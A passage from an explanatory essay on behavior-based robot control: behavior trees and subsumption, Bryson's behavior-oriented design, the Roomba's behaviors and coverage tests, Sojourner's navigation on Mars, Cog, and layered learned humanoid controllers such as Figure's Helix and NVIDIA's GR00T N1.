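Behavior trees are a later way to program the sequencer. Robotics adopted them from computer games. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) cites an early proposal to use them to make drone controllers more modular.

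A behavior tree is a diagram whose end points, or leaves, are conditions to check and actions to perform. Many times a second, the program starts at the top and works down. Each part it visits returns one of three results: success, failure or running. Two kinds of branching point do most of the work. A sequence goes through its parts in order and stops at the first that hasn't succeeded. A fallback goes through its parts in order and stops at the first that hasn't failed. The office robot's tree could be a sequence of four parts:

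- Fallback: is everything at least half a meter away? If not, turn away.
- Fallback: is the battery at 20 percent or more? If not, drive to the charger and charge.
- Fallback: is the robot at its destination? If not, drive there.
- Hand over the parcel.

When the robot is halfway down the corridor and its battery is good, the first two conditions succeed and the third fails, so the robot drives. If a person steps in front of it, the first condition fails on the next pass. The robot turns away, and the program no longer reaches the driving action. The robot resumes driving once the person has gone. If a colleague carries the robot to its destination, the third condition succeeds and the robot hands over the parcel at once.

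The tree also has a fault that makes the robot dither. The robot reaches the charger at 19 percent battery, charges to 20, leaves, falls below 20 and goes back. The engineer can fix this without adding memory by having the battery check require 80 percent at the charger and 20 percent everywhere else. The robot's location then supplies the context, in keeping with Brooks's approach.

Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren (2017) connect behavior trees to subsumption in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Hybrid Control Systems*. They describe a subsumption controller as a ranked set of layers. In situation x, layer i produces a command uᵢ(x) and a signal sᵢ(x), which is 1 if the layer requests control and 0 otherwise. The robot carries out the command of the highest-ranked layer whose signal is 1.

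The equivalent tree has the layers under one fallback, highest rank first. Each leaf issues uᵢ(x) and returns "running" if sᵢ(x) is 1; otherwise it returns "failure". The fallback tries the leaves in order and stops at the first one that returns "running", which is the layer subsumption would have chosen.

The proof applies to subsumption as a ranked list of complete controllers. It leaves out the wires that enter the middle of a layer, such as the one that gave Allen's Avoid module the forces computed in level 0. Hartley and Pipitone complained most about these wires. Behavior trees therefore reproduce the priorities of Brooks's design but not these connections.

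The other part of the result concerns sequential composition, an older method in which each control program brings the robot into a region from which the next one works. For example, one program brings the robot close to a doorway, and another can take it through from anywhere nearby. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) notes that the programs in sequential composition usually indicate which others they can switch to. In a behaviour tree, each part only returns its result, and the branching point above it determines what runs next.

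### Which complaints the trees remove

A parent in a behavior tree gets one of three results from each part below it, so it can't depend on how that part works. This fixes the main complaint of 1991, that upper layers depend on the internals of lower ones. But parts can still depend on each other, because common software libraries let the leaves share variables through a blackboard. A programmer who renames or redefines one of these variables can break a distant branch.

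The trees also let engineers set a behavior's priority regardless of when they built it. An engineer can write the speed protection last and still give it the highest priority, or rank it differently in different branches, so that this low-level behavior takes control when it should.

Changes to the vehicle are only partly easier to handle. A heavier aircraft still needs new numbers in several leaves. One correction is enough if those leaves all use the same stored minimum speed, but that depends on good programming, which the tree does not enforce.

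Behavior trees still have trouble with similar states that call for different actions. Current sensor readings can't distinguish an aircraft that is taking off from one that has just landed, so a tree also needs a stored variable. Biggar, Zamani and Shames, in *An Expressiveness Hierarchy of Behavior Trees and Related Architectures* (2021), compared trees with and without such variables and found that the variables let a tree express more but make it harder to read. A leaf can finish only with success or failure, which can also hide information. A leaf that fails to open a door returns "failure" whether the door is locked or somebody is leaning on it, although the agent should take another route in the first case and wait in the second. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) extends the trees to allow more results.

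Colledanchise and Ögren also prove that a tree finishes within a known time if its parts meet certain conditions. In a sequence, roughly, each part must finish within a known time and must not undo what earlier parts achieved. The office robot violates the second condition, because driving to the destination drains the battery that the second part of its tree is supposed to keep charged. If it leaves the charger at 80 percent for a distant room and turns back at 20 percent, it has used 60 and needs another 60 to return. It runs flat a third of the way back, even though it followed the tree throughout. Avoiding this requires estimating the whole trip, which Gat would assign to the deliberator.

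### Bryson's case for keeping the modules

In response to the same difficulties, Joanna Bryson kept Brooks's modules but gave up the idea that selection should emerge from their wiring. In *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, she argues that the most useful modules correspond to the agent's abilities, each containing the perception and action routines for one ability and whatever it needs to store. But avoiding sequences and hierarchies altogether makes it hard to specify which module has priority, and the complaints of Hartley and Pipitone support this point. A central system that focuses attention, however, may fail to notice dangers.

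Her method, behavior-oriented design, puts action selection in a separate module with its own representation. The designer writes a reactive plan, a ranked set of steps, each with the condition that triggers it. For the office robot, the top level might list avoiding people, charging and delivering, and the program would check this list on every cycle. Under "deliver" would be a second ranked list, checked only during deliveries: hand over the parcel if at the right door, otherwise go there. Because the program keeps checking the top level, a person in the corridor can interrupt a delivery at any point, which reduces the risk of missing a danger. An agent that checked its plan selectively in this way also did well in Tyrrell's simulated world.

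Changing a priority then means reordering a list, without touching the modules. Designers alternate between adding abilities and simplifying the existing design. They can move some of the work from a complicated plan into a module, and can split a complicated module or move its decisions into the plan. This process responds directly to the observation that upper layers "become increasingly complex", though it depends on the designer's discipline as much as Brooks's rules did.

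A module's own memory can also make learning easier. In *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, Bryson asks why behavior-based designers had not used modularity systematically for learning, where it should help. Learning is a search, and a module can narrow it by storing only the few quantities that matter for its ability. For example, the module that drives the office robot could record how much charge each trip uses without needing a general model of the building.

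Bryson has conceded a good deal to the critics. Her agents have a central selector, designed by hand, and modules that store things. Unlike the three-layer robots, they have no separate program that searches for a course of action. For some tasks this matters little. If the driving module has learned that the distant room takes 70 percent of the battery each way, the plan can include a step that refuses any delivery when the robot has too little charge for the round trip. The robot would then refuse this trip, which needs more than a full battery, instead of stranding itself in the corridor. But someone has to think of adding that step, whereas a planner with a model of the battery could work out that the robot can't make the trip.

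## Behavior-based control in products, vehicles and current robots

A floor cleaner does not need the trip planning that the office robot needed, because it can go to any uncleaned patch next. Joseph Jones, who had worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s, took advantage of this when he and Paul Sandin designed the Roomba for iRobot, a company that Brooks had co-founded. The Roomba went on sale in September 2002, and according to iRobot, six million had sold by 2010.

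### Cruise, Escape and an arbiter

In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020) explains that a robot needs at least two behaviors to drive around and get past obstacles. Cruise always commands the motors to drive forward, whatever the sensors detect. Escape monitors two switches behind the front bumper. It commands a spin to the right if the left switch closes and a spin to the left if the right switch closes. When neither is closed, it sends no command. An arbiter gives control of the motors to the highest-priority behavior that is issuing a command, and Escape outranks Cruise. The robot therefore drives until it hits something, turns until the way is clear, and drives forward again.

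Part of its robustness comes from its shape. Jones and Sandin made the body round and put the drive wheels on its diameter, so the robot can always spin in place to get away from whatever it has hit. A square robot might be unable to turn in a tight corner, and its programmers would need a more complex way to free it.

Friends advised the designers to have the robot remember where it had been and not go there again. The robot would have to know its position, and around 2000 a system for measuring position would have added over $1,000 to the cost. The robot could instead estimate its position from the turning of its wheels, but wheels slip, and the errors accumulate until the robot leaves whole strips of floor uncleaned. A robot that moves at random avoids this problem because it doesn't need to know its position.

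The product needed more than two behaviors. Jones and Mass's (2004) patent, *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, describes layers of behaviors that run in parallel under a priority rule, on a chip with 256 bytes of working memory. In the preferred design, the robot starts with a widening spiral and stops when it bumps into something or has gone a set distance. It then bounces off obstacles a random number of times, between about 5 and 15, follows an obstacle's edge for a limited distance, and goes back to bouncing. If the average distance between bumps is long, the robot is probably on open floor and can start another spiral.

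The robot does a little more than react to its latest sensor reading. It stores a count of bumps and an average, which summarize its surroundings without a map.

Jones and Mass also list signs that the robot is stuck: the motors stall more and more often, a sensor stays on too long, or the sensors register nothing for too long. The robot can respond by following the obstacle's edge or by switching itself off. Allen's Whenlook module also responded to a symptom without information about its cause, but switching off works as a last resort for the Roomba only because somebody in the house will eventually find it and pick it up.

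### How much floor it covers

Jones and Mass say that a randomly moving robot needs about five times as long as one that never repeats itself to be confident of covering 98 percent of an empty room. A simple model gives a similar figure. If the robot's passes are equally likely to land anywhere, then driving far enough to cover the floor once without overlap leaves a fraction 1/e of it, about 37 percent, uncovered. After n times that distance, the uncovered fraction is e⁻ⁿ, which falls to 2 percent when n is about 3.9. Five times the distance leaves a reasonable margin for unlucky runs.

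Furniture makes the robot's coverage more uneven by dividing a room into chambers. Jones and Mass compare the robot to gas released in one chamber, which takes time to spread to the others. The robot cleans the area around its starting point thoroughly and may run out of battery before cleaning the far side.

In *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem*, Vaussard, Fink and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL report an independent test of seven robot vacuums. They ran the robots in a two-room test apartment of 15.5 square meters and tracked them with an overhead camera. Three robots, including a Roomba 770, moved at random with additions such as spirals and wall following. Three others located themselves with a camera aimed at the ceiling, and one used a laser scanner. Each robot made 5 to 11 runs.

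Even the slowest mapping robot finished three times faster on average than the robots that moved randomly, which could not compute how much floor they had covered and kept going long after they had stopped reaching new areas. Mapping also saved energy overall, because the shorter run more than made up for the laser system, which drew only 1.9 of the roughly 30 watts its robot used while cleaning.

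The random robots were slow but reliably covered the floor. Two of the camera robots missed a spot between the sofa, a wall and a bin in half their runs. The third reached it in all 11 runs because it planned its path in narrower strips. A planner that classifies a gap as too narrow will skip it every time, while a robot that wanders has another chance with each pass. The coverage figures are too high for every robot, since the team counted the floor under the whole body and not just under the brush.

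### Why later robots had maps

By the time of the Swiss test, stores sold robots for $250 to $600 that could locate themselves. The objection to maps that Jones had faced, which was mainly about price, no longer applied.

Customers had their own reasons for wanting maps. Vaussard and colleagues also gave Roombas to nine households for six months. People were particularly annoyed when the robot missed a patch in the middle of a room, and they wanted it to clean rooms in a certain order. One mother left it in a large living room for five minutes, moved it to another room, and then found the living room half cleaned. The robot was working as designed, but it needed far more time than she had given it.

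Robots that rely on maps can fail in ways that simpler robots do not. iRobot advises owners of its camera-equipped models that dark rooms can cause problems with navigation and coverage, whereas the original Roomba's bumper worked just as well in the dark.

### What sales can and cannot establish

Millions of robots worked around furniture, cables and pets that their designers had never seen, and customers kept buying them. This was a larger test than anything in Brooks's laboratory went through, and it is good evidence that a few behaviors under fixed priorities can be robust on one narrow task.

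Vaussard and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most households had to change the layout of their homes to make the robot work well. SRI's team had similarly prepared Shakey's rooms to suit it.

Sales also depend on much besides control. A focus group liked a prototype but halved the price it would pay when told that the robot had a carpet sweeper and no vacuum, so Jones added a tiny three-watt vacuum. He lists Brooks's later company Rethink Robotics among the robot makers that had closed by 2020, and blames such failures on cost, technology that wasn't ready and robots that had no useful job. iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025, 23 years after its robots began cleaning floors.

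Buyers are poor judges of coherence, too. Jones and Mass treat "perceived effectiveness" as a design goal in its own right, because people rate a robot more highly if its movements look deliberate. Jones says observers invariably credit the Roomba with intentions and intricate plans it doesn't have, as Brooks had argued observers do.

The Roomba's goals rarely conflict. Escaping from a chair leg only delays cleaning by a second or two. An animal that must choose between food and water gives up one for the other, and the Roomba's sales are not evidence of how well behavior-based control handles such choices.

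### Sojourner on Mars

NASA's 11.5-kilogram Sojourner rover landed on Mars with the Pathfinder spacecraft in July 1997. Radio signals took so long to reach it that operators on Earth could not steer it around a rock they saw at the last moment, and nobody could pick it up if it got stuck.

The rover's rule for choosing a path used no map and came from the behavior-based school. Matthies, Gat and colleagues cite Brooks's 1986 paper for it in *Mars Microrover Navigation*. If the rover detected no hazard, it moved forward and turned toward its goal. If it detected a hazard on the left, it turned right on the spot until it detected none, and it did the reverse for a hazard on the right. If the hazard was straight ahead, it turned right if that side was clear and left otherwise.

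The rest of the software ran as a single loop rather than in layers. The loop carried out one command at a time, with interrupts for urgent events such as contact with the bumper, according to Morrison and Nguyen's *On-Board Software for the Mars Pathfinder Microrover*. The rover had too little power to drive and use its radio at once, so parallel processes would have helped little.

The rover stopped every 6.5 centimeters and projected laser stripes on the ground ahead. Its cameras recorded how the stripes bent, and the program computed the height of 20 points. The program treated a sudden change in height between neighboring points as a rock or a hole, and missing points close to the rover as a possible drop. Each scan took 20 seconds on a processor that executed about 100,000 instructions a second, so the rover averaged about eight meters an hour.

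Unlike the published rule, the flight software also stored the direction the rover first turned at a given spot. The rover kept turning that way on later turns there, a minimal form of persistence meant to stop it from swinging back and forth between two hazards. It discarded the record as soon as it had got past them.

Before launch, Matthies and colleagues tested the path rule on Rocky 3.2, a rebuilt version of Rocky III, in an indoor arena of sand and rocks. In the first three rows below, the rover had to reach a point 7.6 meters away through rocks that were all large enough to count as obstacles. In the last row, the rocks were a mixture of sizes typical of Mars as a whole.

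| Terrain | Runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 obstacles per square meter | 12 | 12 |
| 0.57 obstacles per square meter | 6 | 6 |
| 0.85 obstacles per square meter | 6 | 4 |
| Typical Martian mixture | 40 | 39 |

In one failure at the highest density, the rover got jammed between two rocks and drained its batteries. In the other, it could not find a way through. The team expected between 0.65 and 2 obstacles per square meter at the landing site, so the rule was likely to work poorly there. A run also counted as a success if the rover's own estimate put it at the goal. In the 40 runs on the typical mixture, that estimate was usually off by about 0.7 meters, and once by 2.45 meters.

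This is much better evidence than most early robots produced, because it shows how performance falls as the task gets harder, but it doesn't include a comparison with a rival design on the same rocks. Matthies and colleagues planned to try maps as an improvement.

People made most of the Sojourner rover's decisions on Mars. Wilcox and Nguyen (1998), in *Sojourner on Mars and Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Rovers*, report that operators used stereo pictures from the lander to mark the points the rover should drive through. For the first 12 Martian days they used mostly low-level commands, such as moving a set distance without avoiding hazards, because the ground near the lander was almost clear. Later they turned on hazard avoidance whenever they thought the rover might meet rocks or drops, and the rover got through such terrain on days 24 and 33.

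The rover operated for 83 Martian days, until the lander lost contact with Earth. It drove on 49 of them, covered about 100 meters, and visited nine rocks and seven patches of soil. Its worst fault was its heading error, which averaged 6.8 percent, mainly because its gyroscope drifted. Operators corrected its position each day using the lander's pictures, and they disabled the gyroscope after day 49.

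Disabling the gyroscope also changed how the rover drove. Until then, it had curved back toward its goal after passing a hazard because, Wilcox and Nguyen explain, turning on the spot toward the goal would have trapped it in dead ends. Without the gyroscope, the software automatically replaced the curves with straight moves and turns on the spot. The sensor fault had apparently removed a protection against getting stuck, although Wilcox and Nguyen report no case of the rover being trapped afterward.

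Sensing the target worked better than estimating position for the Sojourner rover, which is consistent with Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. For a rock named Souffle, operators gave the rover approximate coordinates and told it to find a rock there. Brian Wilcox of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory said in SpaceWar's *Sojourner's "Smarts" Reflect Latest in Automation* (1997) that drift alone would have put the rover more than 30 centimeters off, but it parked within 4 centimeters of the intended spot.

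Sojourner was robust over the few meters between marked points. About seven people weighed promising rocks against safe routes and available power, and wrote a new sequence of commands every day, so the mission's coherence came mostly from them.

### Cog and Brooks's later views

In *From Earwigs to Humans* (1997), whose title echoes Kirsh's, Brooks conceded that behavior-based robots had mostly emulated how insects move and navigate, with very little work on handling objects. To address this, his group had been building Cog, a humanoid head, torso and arms with 21 degrees of freedom, since 1993.

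Cog could follow a moving object with its eyes, turn toward sounds, point at things and imitate a nod. Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1999), in *The Cog Project*, admitted that they had designed such abilities independently, as if each had complete control of the body. For example, if a face appears while Cog is handling an object, the robot should look up, but the face shouldn't keep distracting it from its work. They expected the number of such conflicts to grow with the square of the number of behaviors, and said that neither they nor other roboticists had found a valid solution.

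This concession is telling because it came from the person who had argued that coherence would emerge from interaction. Walking robots like Genghis did not face the problem because they had only one thing to do.

In *The Relationship Between Matter and Life* (2001), Brooks asked why robots and simulated creatures still seemed so much less alive than animals. He suggested that the models might have a few wrong settings, be too simple, lack computing power, or be missing some principle nobody had yet thought of. By then he no longer claimed that more layers would be enough.

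Several companies hope that humanoid robots will learn to use their hands from videos of people and from recordings of people operating robots remotely. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which such data mostly leaves out. This is the old demand that robots sense the right things, and it applies whether or not their control is layered.

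### Fast controllers under slower models

The robots he was criticizing do have something like layers. Figure, an American company that makes humanoids, announced a control system called Helix in February 2025. According to Figure, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) interprets the scene and a spoken or written request seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, converts the model's output into upper-body movements 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure described a third network beneath these two that runs 1,000 times a second to keep the whole body balanced. The company says this network replaced over 100,000 lines of hand-written code.

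NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar split and reports test results. Its vision-language model runs 10 times a second and its action network 120 times a second. On a physical humanoid, the system completed 76.8 percent of trials on average, against 46.4 percent for an established method of learning movements from demonstrations. NVIDIA ran the comparison itself, and its system had also been trained on far more data from other sources, so the result doesn't show that the split caused the improvement.

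Like subsumption, both designs have the advantage that the fast part keeps correcting the movement while the slow part is still computing. They differ from Brooks's robots in how the parts depend on each other. Allen's bottom layer could avoid people on its own, and Brooks had debugged it before he built the next. In Helix, the 200-hertz network receives its goal from the model above as a list of numbers, and Figure trained the two together, so the fast network has no task it can do alone. An engineer also can't find priorities by inspecting the wiring, because training has spread them over millions of parameters.

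In this respect these robots are closer to Tooth and Rocky III, whose higher layers advised the lower ones, and to Gat's three-layer designs, but they use learned networks instead of hand-written routines. The slow model does the sequencer's job of deciding what to do now, and it can be hard to tell whether it also plans.

The published demonstrations mostly give the robot one request at a time, such as picking up an object that a person names. The robot doesn't have to weigh the request against a low battery or a second task that becomes more urgent while it works. Cog's problem with the face and the object doesn't arise in such trials, so a high success rate isn't evidence that a learned model has solved it.
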